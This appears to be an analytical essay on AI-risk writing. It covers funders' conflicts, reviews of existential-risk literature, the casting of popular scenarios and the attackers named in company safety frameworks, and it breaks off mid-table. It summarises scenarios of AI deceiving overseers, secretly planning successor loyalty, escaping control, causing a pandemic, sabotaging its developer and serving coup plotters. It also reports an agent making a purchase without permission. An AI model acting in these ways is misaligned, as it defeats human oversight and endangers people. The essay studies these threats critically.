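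Critics usually overlook a good reason to be suspicious of the funders, which is that people who paid for warnings about AI also stood to gain if Anthropic did well. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic also took part. However, the *Bulletin* lists speed limits, liability laws and veto committees among the restrictions on AI that Tallinn wants, and these would probably cost AI companies money.

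Warnings are more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make them. Ball recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. He expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later dropped the condition. Leaving is less of a sacrifice for someone with another job to go to, and Coefficient Giving now looks for staff at AI companies who might start safety projects with its money.

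Many people who warn about AI have never worked for an AI company. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people, decades before anyone sold chatbots. In the 2026 expert panel, only nine of the 227 members with a recorded employer type worked for a leading AI company. Academics can still depend on the same few funders, but a grant from Coefficient Giving does not give them equity in Anthropic.

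People with very different interests can also sign the same warning. Lennard recalls that in 2023 hundreds of people, including the heads of the major AI companies, researchers, investors and academics, signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. A wish to sell AI might explain why the executives signed, but not why academics with nothing to sell did.

Coxon's resignation was an attack on the companies as well as a warning. Ball reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Coxon's accusation is hard to see as marketing for Anthropic, which hoped to sell shares to the public. But it supports part of the critics' case, because it suggests that the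 company's warnings have not slowed it down. If critics count warnings, resignations and even attacks on Anthropic as advertisements for the power of its technology, no evidence could count against their claim that the warnings are marketing.

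## What systematic reviews of AI risk texts have found

Critics who say that fears of AI reflect start-ups or slave revolts usually pick their own examples. Systematic reviewers decide in advance how to search for texts and what to look for in them, so that others can repeat the work. Two recent studies of AI risk texts come fairly close to this standard, and two others are detailed readings of a handful of texts.

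Even a careful review procedure requires someone to choose the texts. For *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a language model write one review from papers it had selected and another from papers the researchers had chosen themselves. They then edited the second review to make a third. The first review was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral, and the researchers concluded that the selection of papers deeply influences what a review says.

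### How the reviewers chose their texts

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reports the most formal search. On 27 September 2024, the three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications, for papers that mentioned AI along with phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 188 records after removing duplicates, and kept 81 papers after reading the abstracts and then the full texts. At least two of the researchers read each paper. They recorded how its authors defined AI, how they estimated when people might lose control of it, and which economic, material and political conditions they discussed.

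Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote the *Loss of Control Playbook* for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three rules:

1. A passage counts as a scenario if it explains how the outcome comes about, either in a detailed story or in a detailed logical argument.
2. It counts as a loss-of-control scenario if it fits at least one of four definitions, which come from a European code of practice, a US bill and two international expert reports.
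3. It counts as concrete if it describes the outcome in enough detail for someone to estimate the economic cost.

Forty scenarios passed the first two rules, and 12 passed all three. The story of the technician who makes a virus would pass the first rule and probably the third, since economists have estimated what pandemics cost. It would fail the second, because the AI does what he asks.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares manifestos from three movements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, represents people who fear extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Gebru's institute, DAIR, represents scholars who study present harms. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines two scenarios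 of gradual decline, which he chose as typical of their kind.

### What the texts leave out

Bareis and colleagues found that most of the 81 papers treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Almost none discussed who owns AI, what infrastructure it needs or what politics surrounds it. One of the few exceptions compared an out-of-control AI to a corporate machine that seeks only a return on capital, much as Chiang did.

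Authors might leave out the owners of AI because they work for those owners, or because they know little about economics. Bareis and colleagues describe the authors as mostly computer scientists and engineers, which fits the second explanation, but do not report who employed them. They also report their results in phrases such as "many papers" and "almost no contribution", so readers cannot tell from the article how many papers mentioned ownership.

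The search also missed most of the literature that this finding seems to describe. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and other publications without peer review dominate the debate, but they left these out because they expected journals to have higher standards. *AI 2027* would not have qualified, and it came out in 2025, after the period the search covered. The paper by Kulveit and colleagues, which is largely about wages, taxes and the state, also came out in 2025. The finding therefore applies only to academic papers up to 2024. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they say that critical voices seem to publish outside the two databases.

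Jedlička looked for a different omission in two scenarios that do discuss economics and politics, one by Kulveit and colleagues and the other in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Jedlička argues that both contain only feedback that makes the danger worse and none that reduces it, such as job losses leading people to elect a government that restricts AI. The public mostly looks on in these scenarios, but workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023.

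This criticism is useful, but it overstates what is missing. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, and explain why both might fail. A government with automated forces would not have to worry, as governments have in the past, that soldiers and police would refuse orders. It might also predict unrest early enough to stop it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. When the power grids then fail, riots break out and speed up the collapse. One of Kasirzadeh's graphs also allows for temporary recoveries.

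People resist in both scenarios but never win. Jedlička mentions the passage on revolution and considers it too brief. The historical examples are good evidence that people would fight back but much weaker evidence that they would succeed, since, as Jedlička concedes, machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect.

In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, which excludes the kind of scenario that Jedlička studied. Four of their 12 concrete scenarios end in human extinction, the most common outcome. They warn that this may be partly because extinction is unusually easy to price.

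Measuring disasters in money also affects whose suffering counts. Because incomes and property values vary between countries, the same epidemic would usually register as a smaller disaster in the technician's city than in London. Stix and colleagues report that most of the literature sets its scenarios in the United States by default. When a scenario's location was unclear, they assumed it was American. Their observation is some of the best evidence in these studies of a national slant, but they give no count, and an American setting may simply reflect where the largest AI companies are.

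### Is the future fixed?

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared their three manifestos on four dimensions.

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments stop superintelligence | Abundance through endless growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Labs and states compete for power, and everyone may lose | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Elites hold power that they should share |
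| Science and technology | Capable of great progress and of destroying us | The answer to every material problem | Political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| Human agency | A global "off switch" for AI development | Free markets | Organising by the communities affected |

They conclude that all three are deterministic, because each presents the future as settled unless people adopt its own remedy. But a prediction that depends on what people do isn't fatalistic, just as a doctor isn't a fatalist for saying that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics. MIRI may be wrong about the danger, but it wouldn't ask governments to act if it thought nothing could be done.

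Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that each manifesto gives its readers very few choices. MIRI offers an international halt or extinction, and Andreessen offers free markets or stagnation. A catastrophe scenario that mentions only one remedy can likewise make it look like the only one possible.

Three texts can't show that three movements think this way. The manifestos also had different purposes. DAIR's sets out how the institute does research, including, for example, that study participants should be paid. It wasn't meant as a forecast, so some of the contrast with MIRI may come from comparing a code of conduct with a warning. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that critical scholars suggest governance is futile, and then that these scholars favour regulation. Probably some hold one view and some the other, which a single text would not reveal.

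### The reviewers' own positions

Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for readers of AI risk texts, with one or more questions under each of five headings.

| Heading, slightly shortened | A question under it, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| How is AI defined, and how is it linked to existential risk? | Does the text equate human abilities with those of machines? |
| Speculative assumptions about AI and loss of control | What would prove that people had lost control? |
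| Indicators of development | Does the text present the risk as something that can be calculated? |
| Socio-political and material embedding | Does it raise questions of ownership, infrastructure or regulation? |
| Who's speaking? And for whom? | Do the authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI? |

The last question is the most relevant to an author's social position, but the checklist does not cover the opposite case, in which a company or a scholar can gain by playing a danger down.

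The reviewers' own backgrounds may also have shaped their findings. Bareis and colleagues draw on technology assessment, which studies how technologies fit into society, and found that the papers said too little about this for AI. Jedlička draws on sociology and found that the texts made too little use of it. Both findings would be expected from reviewers who know these fields, but they could still be correct, since specialists are often the first to notice that their subject is missing.

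Money explains less. The German research ministry funded the review by Bareis and colleagues under a grant number that, according to the acknowledgements in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), belongs to a project on the "systemic and existential risks" of AI. Bareis and colleagues call the futures in the papers they reviewed speculative "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones, even though researchers with such a grant might be expected to find existential risk important. Their advice to study AI's place in society does suit the "systemic" half of the project, so a determined critic could still see a financial interest there.

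The reviewers' verdict also goes further than a review of this kind can support. They found papers that assumed machines would become conscious without explaining how, and others that calculated the odds of catastrophe from very little evidence. Many authors therefore argued badly, but this doesn't make the danger implausible, because people can give bad arguments for true conclusions. The reviewers could also be hard to satisfy. They criticised authors who estimated a probability for creating an "aura" of objectivity, and authors who expected a sudden breakthrough for not saying what signs to look for.

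Oldenburg and Papyshev also have a preferred policy. They want governments to learn from harms that have already happened, as nuclear regulators did after the accident at Three Mile Island. They acknowledge the objection that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it, but they don't resolve it.

### Sceptical judgements that have dated

Bareis and colleagues published their review 16 months after their literature search, and parts of it were out of date by then. Several of the papers they reviewed cited a survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. In the 2023 survey, the corresponding date for a similar milestone was 2047.

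The sceptical papers have also become dated. Bareis and colleagues praise the philosopher David Thorstad for pointing out that hardware was improving more slowly and that research was becoming less productive. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). That is slower than in 2023, but companies can still add computing power by buying more chips, even if each new chip is only slightly better.

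The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Thorstad may still be right that physical limits will eventually stop the growth, but a reader can no longer dismiss the danger on the grounds that progress is already slowing.

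Rehak (2025) was more categorical in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, classing every existing AI system as "domain-specific" and calling "general purpose" a misleading marketing term for language models. Rehak wrote that many of the models' answers were well-phrased commonplaces or falsehoods. When Phan and colleagues launched Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, every model they tested scored below 10 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools. Bareis and colleagues rightly warn against treating test scores as proof of general ability, but a system that can answer most of these questions is not confined to one domain.

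Some of Rehak's other claims depend on definitions, so new evidence can't make them outdated. Rehak says that AI systems cannot act, since action requires intention and a moment of conscious decision. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which someone asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest version of a product, and it bought one without permission. Rehak could reply that this was not an action, but the customer would still have been charged. A catastrophe scenario likewise requires only that an AI system cause harm, whether or not its behavior counts as action.

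*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) discusses the popular texts that the database search missed. It calls the warnings in *AI 2027* and in a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares an ideological distraction, inflated by a financial bubble that hides lagging revenues. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of that year. This is still small compared with trillions of dollars of investment, so there may well be a bubble. But investors have lost fortunes on railways that worked, and a crash in AI shares would similarly not show that AI was harmless.

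### The missing comparison of authors

None of these studies tests whether authors in different social positions write different scenarios. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave professions, politics, demographics and geography to future research. Bareis and colleagues mention the professions of the writers they reviewed but do not compare what each profession wrote.

Sorting authors into camps is difficult. Bareis and colleagues name Andreessen among the people who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison, his manifesto presents talk of existential risk as an obstacle to progress. Misclassifying him could distort any conclusion about the wealth or politics of people who fear AI.

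The closest thing to a comparison by social position is a study by Onur Bakiner, which Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise. Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found that stakeholder groups framed their concerns differently. Because these were submissions about a proposed law, respondents had reason to stress whatever would help their own side. They might write differently if asked to imagine a catastrophe.

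A better comparison would be fairly easy to make. Bareis and colleagues have published the list of papers they reviewed, so another team could look up each author's discipline, employer and funders, then count how often each group mentions who owns the AI. If economists with no ties to the industry left out the owners as often as computer scientists at AI companies did, neither professional background nor employment would explain the omission very well.

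## Threats, victims and rescuers in the best-known scenarios

Nobody has yet compared a large sample of authors, so the best available evidence comes from asking the same questions about a few scenarios: who wrote each one, who is the threat, whose mistake starts the disaster, who suffers first, who could stop it, and who never appears. Six hand-picked texts can illustrate how an author's position might matter, but not how often it does. Choosing different texts would also change the pattern. Including Citrini Research's story of an economic crisis, for example, would have given office workers a larger part.

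### The authors and their plots

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which tried to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people would follow human intentions. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, as reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the company treated his asking outside experts for feedback on a safety document as a leak. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, and launched a fund to invest in artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the essay, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected it to lead quickly to superintelligence by automating AI research. He feared that China would steal the technology from careless American companies, or that nobody would be able to control it.

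Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, wrote *AI 2027* with four others. Eli Lifland is a champion forecaster, Thomas Larsen did safety research at MIRI, Romeo Dean was a Harvard student, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from over 100 people, according to the website, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story roughly as follows:

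1. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI to speed up its own research.
2. In February 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models, which helps the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, to keep up.
3. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded it for seeming honest, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.
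4. The safety team becomes suspicious, and somebody leaks its memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to go on using Agent-4.
5. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The American and Chinese AIs later make a secret deal, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers build an AI that obeys the committee.

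Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president and a former Google engineer, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book includes a story about Sable, an AI built by the fictional company Galvanic. Sable hides its intentions, escapes, and gathers money and human helpers. It then causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI, and eventually becomes powerful enough to no longer need them.

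*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit in Prague and colleagues in several countries, describes people losing influence bit by bit, so it has no such plot.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyses how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Tom Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, the British research institute that published the report. The report describes three dangers: leaders could replace their staff with AI loyal only to them, somebody could build secret loyalties into an AI, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

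The last text, *Advanced AI* by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It describes five futures, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The team consulted experts and, like Britain's Government Office for Science, built its scenarios from combinations of the main uncertainties. Each future has its own dangers, so the set doesn't fit into one row of the table below.

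| Scenario | Threat | Whose mistake starts it | Who suffers first | Who could stop it | Absent, or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | China's government, or a superintelligence that nobody controls | American AI companies with weak security | The United States and its allies | The US government, once insiders have warned it | Ordinary voters |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 and its successors | OpenBrain's leaders | Junior programmers lose work, and in one ending almost everyone later dies | The committee, the President and alignment researchers | Africa, South America and most of Asia |
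| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Sable | Galvanic, and governments that let companies race | People infected in the pandemic | Governments that ban superintelligence in time | A human villain |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Nobody in particular | Firms and states that replace people to keep up with rivals | People who live on their wages | Citizens and governments, while they still have influence | A villain and a date |
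| *AI-Enabled Coups* | Heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials | Companies and governments that let a few people control AI | Citizens, even in established democracies | Other people in those companies and governments | An AI with aims of its own |

### China as the thief

Both former OpenAI researchers describe China as the thief. Aschenbrenner (2024) complains that the leading labs are handing the secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". In *AI 2027*, China has only about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and falls behind on algorithms too, so its leaders decide to steal a model. This fits the claim that people who work in America imagine America's main rival as the enemy.

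The authors also have evidence, though. Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that security experts at the big labs think China has probably got into the labs' systems already and could take anything it really wanted. This is a good reason to think China could steal a model, but a weaker one for making China the only thief. A company that can't keep out Chinese spies may not be able to keep out Russian ones either. The experts also belong to the same small community as the authors, so an auditor would want to see records of break-ins.

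The theft may not be necessary to the plot. It keeps DeepCent only about two months behind OpenBrain, and fear of losing this lead is the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4. But the other American companies are only about six months behind, so OpenBrain's leaders might have felt rushed even without the theft.

Kokotajlo and colleagues are critical of the Americans. In the ending in which almost everyone dies, China's leader is frightened enough to offer "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

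The hopeful ending of AI 2027 is more patriotic. The American AI stays loyal, while the Chinese one betrays its government. The Communist Party falls in a bloodless coup, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding "but obvious US control". AI 2027 attributes the difference between the two AIs to OpenBrain taking time to fix its model, whereas DeepCent has fewer chips and experts and can't spare the time. This is a reasonable explanation of why China's AI fails, but it doesn't explain why American control of the world belongs in a hopeful ending. AI 2027 does say that neither ending is a recommendation, and it expresses concern about how few people control the AI.

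Chinese authors can also put the villain abroad. The novelist Chen Qiufan wrote the stories in *AI 2041* (2021), his book with the investor Kai-Fu Lee. In one, "Quantum Genocide", a rogue computer scientist in Munich uses AI in a revenge plot that endangers the world. This could mirror an American fear of China, but Chen may have chosen Munich only because the book's ten stories are set in different parts of the world. None of the six main texts comes from China, Africa, South Asia or Latin America, which is the largest gap in the comparison.

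### Who gets to decide

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs (quoted in *Situational Awareness*, a set of university slides from 2024). The informed group in *AI 2027* is about as small. In early 2027, about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 officials, apart from spies, know what the company's secret model can do. Later, ten people vote on Agent-4, and humanity's survival depends on how two of them vote.

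Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Congress and the courts don't stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. This may be true while the research is secret, but it is less convincing after the leak. Congress then issues subpoenas, and in the hopeful ending public pressure helps persuade the committee to slow down. The public therefore affects the outcome, although it appears mainly in opinion polls and protests.

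Davidson gives a more general reason for expecting a small cast. In *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), an interview with Rob Wiblin, he says that the chips for a leading AI system already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so very few organisations can build one. Even dictators now depend on other people, as the summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, but AI could replace those people. This argument doesn't depend on where its author lives. If it is right, the scenarios have few decision-makers at least partly because of the technology, and not just because of their authors' social circle.

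The usual justification for giving other countries small roles is that few have leading AI companies, but that doesn't mean all the decision-makers have to be American or Chinese. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the Middle East, Africa and South America get a single sentence, in which they "watch uneasily". European leaders hold summits and call for their own AI effort, without much result. Alexander justifies this more bluntly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post about the sequel, writing that no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI.

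In *AI 2027*, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power by August 2027, and China has 10 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent or so is twice China's share, but it is scattered among many countries, none of which has a company to match China's DeepCent. *AI 2027* therefore has some reason to treat China as the stronger rival, though some of those countries could matter if they pooled their computers.

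Taiwan is an even odder omission. In the story, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Chinese hawks discuss blockading or invading the island, but nobody asks what its government wants. Alexander writes that all the important chip companies are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". An author in Taipei would probably have realised that even a client state might manage to delay some shipments for a few weeks, which could matter in a story where the lead is two months.

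The European scenarios show less of this confidence about who matters and what will happen. They include a future in which AI stalls, and they are meant to help policymakers prepare for very different outcomes. This might be because Europeans have to live with decisions made in California and Beijing. It might equally be because professional planners, wherever they live, prefer sets of futures to single stories. The six texts are not six independent opinions, since Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the European scenarios, gave feedback on a later AI Futures Project story, as did all three people who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*.

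### Who gets hurt

In "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain releases a model in July 2027 that is cheaper and better than its typical employee. The chapter, "The Cheap Remote Worker", features American programmers, consultants, start-ups and gamers. Such a model would also threaten the jobs of people in Bangalore and Manila who do office work for foreign companies, perhaps sooner than those of many Americans. "AI 2027" reports American unemployment, the American stock market and OpenBrain's approval rating, but nothing about these workers. It explains why foreign governments have so little power, but that doesn't justify leaving out foreign victims.

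This is probably the clearest sign of the authors' milieu in *AI 2027*. The reason may be that the authors know programmers and start-ups well, or that the plot follows the people who make decisions. Either way, *AI 2027* lacks the chapter that a minister in the Philippines would most need for planning.

*Gradual Disempowerment* has less of this problem, because it is about wage-earners and citizens in general. But its figures for labour's share of income and consumers' share of spending are American, although its first author works in Prague. Those figures may have been the easiest to find, as with the factories in World3. Countries with large informal economies or weak welfare states might follow a different path.

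Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they don't defend the details of their story. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing the winning moves. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win, but not necessarily through a pandemic. This is a fair answer to a critic who thinks one step in the story is unlikely. But it assumes that the AI is far stronger than its opponents and working against them, which the book's other arguments have to establish. The details can still influence readers, who will probably remember the pandemic better than the chess comparison.

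### Rescuers who share the authors' profession

In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers with access to its secret work. It brings in several dozen more from outside, which makes the team about five times larger and reduces groupthink. The larger team catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down, and has a trustworthy replacement by January 2028. Several of the scenario's authors have worked on AI safety, so the rescuers closely resemble them.

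AI 2027 says OpenBrain would call in outside alignment researchers because hardly anyone else has the right experience. It estimates that each leading company has between zero and a few dozen people who think about how to align superhuman systems. This shortage explains why OpenBrain would seek help, but not why the researchers would succeed in about three months. The ending that seemed most plausible, in which almost everyone dies, was written first, and the rescue was then worked out by asking what would most likely have kept humans in control. The rescue is therefore a best guess about how things could go well, not a prediction that they will.

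Yudkowsky and Soares instead want governments to come to the rescue by stopping the development of advanced AI. They head an alignment institute and have spent much of their careers on alignment, but they don't expect alignment researchers to solve the problem in time. This is evidence against the idea that people simply cast themselves as the heroes of their scenarios.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, the suspects and the rescuers come from the same institutions. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share those systems with several other parties. They want governments to oversee the projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. It makes sense to give these jobs to companies and governments, since only they have the access to do most of them. But a president planning a coup won't supervise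 himself, so the remedies depend on others in the government having enough power to object.

A trade unionist might have added strikes, since a general strike defeated the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920. Davidson and colleagues could answer that strikes would have little effect once AI did the work. That would be a good reply about the late stages of automation, but workers could strike before then.

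### Authors who fear their own side

The villains in these scenarios are often the authors' former employers. Aschenbrenner blames American labs for their poor security soon after one of them fired him. Kokotajlo's OpenBrain hides its progress from the public, ignores its safety team and lobbies the White House. He and his colleagues compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who treats regulations as an annoyance, much as Chiang compares superintelligence to Silicon Valley. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup, and adds that one could happen even in an established democracy.

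In Alex Kastner's story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published in October 2025, the head of OpenBrain secretly makes the company's AI loyal to himself. The government steps in too late, and he becomes the real power behind an American president. Members of the project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become a dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that the AI itself doesn't take over. Kastner notes that this fear is older than the story. In an email that later came out in court, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that the organisation had been set up partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and worried that its structure might allow one.

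These examples count against the idea that authors always blame foreigners or the poor, and against a simple version of the idea that they omit whatever is awkward for them, since it is awkward to accuse old colleagues of risking everyone's lives. But the examples fit the idea that authors write about what they know. Someone who has watched a company ignore its safety team can easily imagine another company doing the same, and this experience may make the story more accurate.

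The phrase "their own side" also needs some care, because Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by the time they wrote, and former employees can have grudges. Aschenbrenner's new side is investors, and Kokotajlo's is safety organisations and their donors. A stricter test is whether authors portray their current colleagues and backers as a danger.

*AI 2027* implicates the AI safety community only slightly. OpenBrain twists safety researchers' warnings about automated AI research into an excuse for secrecy. Otherwise, the community mostly appears as people who are right but whom nobody believes. The scenario has no donor who pays for safety research while holding shares in the company that causes the disaster. Its authors could easily have imagined one, since Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists among the team Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic, one of Anthropic's early investors.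 They may have left out such a donor because the subject was awkward, or because they thought it unimportant to the plot.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more candid than *AI 2027* about their own movement's part in the problem. They acknowledge that a conference held by their institute helped the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, meet their first major investor.

### How the authors have changed their scenarios

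The AI Futures Project has moved its AI forecasts both later and earlier. In November 2025 it added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year for AGI, while the authors' median dates were somewhat later. A month later, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted that full automation of coding would take about three to five years longer than the team's earlier model had suggested. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly earlier forecasts again in August. The project's feed also lists a post from 10 November 2026 whose title says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all.

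Authors who only wanted to frighten people or defend their first prediction would have had little reason to publish the later dates. The changes suggest that the team revises its dates in response to evidence, but they don't show that it chooses its villains and rescuers that way.

The AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They track down almost all the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, and raise the limit on AI's abilities at the same pace. China is now a partner, though one that will cheat if it can. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team also wants to spread power across more companies and countries.

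Other countries still have very little say. They get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, and in return they follow the rules. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and thinks including them isn't strictly necessary but is "a nice gesture". The reason is again that they can't do much with AI. But this is a plan for how the world should be run rather than a forecast of who will hold power, so someone in Nairobi could accept every fact in it and still object to having no vote.

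Alexander is open about another national slant in the plan. It assumes that America will make only good choices, while everyone else will behave as they naturally would, including by trying to thwart America. The reason is that the plan is advice to Americans and has to work even if other countries don't cooperate willingly. The assumption makes sense for that purpose, and it is a harder test of the plan than assuming that everyone is wise. But advice to Beijing would have to assume a wise China and an America that might cheat.

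A reader who commented on the announcement noticed an assumption that comes from the authors' profession rather than their country. By 2028, the political leaders in the scenario have come to see AI much as the AI safety community does, as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from relations with China. The reader thought that most politicians would treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that an American government this worried would take over the AI companies. Something close to that happens in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*.

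## Which attackers company safety policies and laws plan for

AI companies also have to choose which attackers to plan for. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that describe how someone could use their models to do enormous harm. Their staff test new models for the abilities this would take. If a model has them, the company adds safeguards before release or, in extreme cases, stops work. Including an attacker in a framework can therefore lead a whole team to test for that threat, which rarely happens when the attacker appears only in a blog post.

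METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with safety frameworks. Nine are American or have American owners, and none is Chinese. The developers also borrow from one another, as OpenAI did when it drew on Meta's framework for its criteria. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and Europe. If the same attacker appears in all of these documents, that is closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

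### The attackers on the lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) first covers people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want a known chemical or biological weapon. It then covers a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that wants a new one. It adds users backed by powerful states once AI can automate research. The policy also covers the AI itself, which could sabotage the company from inside, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

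OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) plans for novices, terrorists, professional hackers and a model that acts against its developer's intentions. It defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the technician who makes a virus in the invented story would count as one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly addresses "low to medium resourced actors" who want weapons of mass destruction, people who use AI for cyberattacks or mass manipulation, and the model itself. Google DeepMind accepts that powerful states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it thinks stronger security against such theft would probably slow innovation too much, partly because AI can also help defenders.

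The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary guide for makers of general-purpose AI who must comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both this code and Californian law. The framework covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is a law for the largest developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

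1. It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carried out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision.
3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

| Document | Outsiders | The AI itself | People inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic training, well-funded teams, users backed by states | Yes | Everyone up to the chief executive, but mostly in recommendations |
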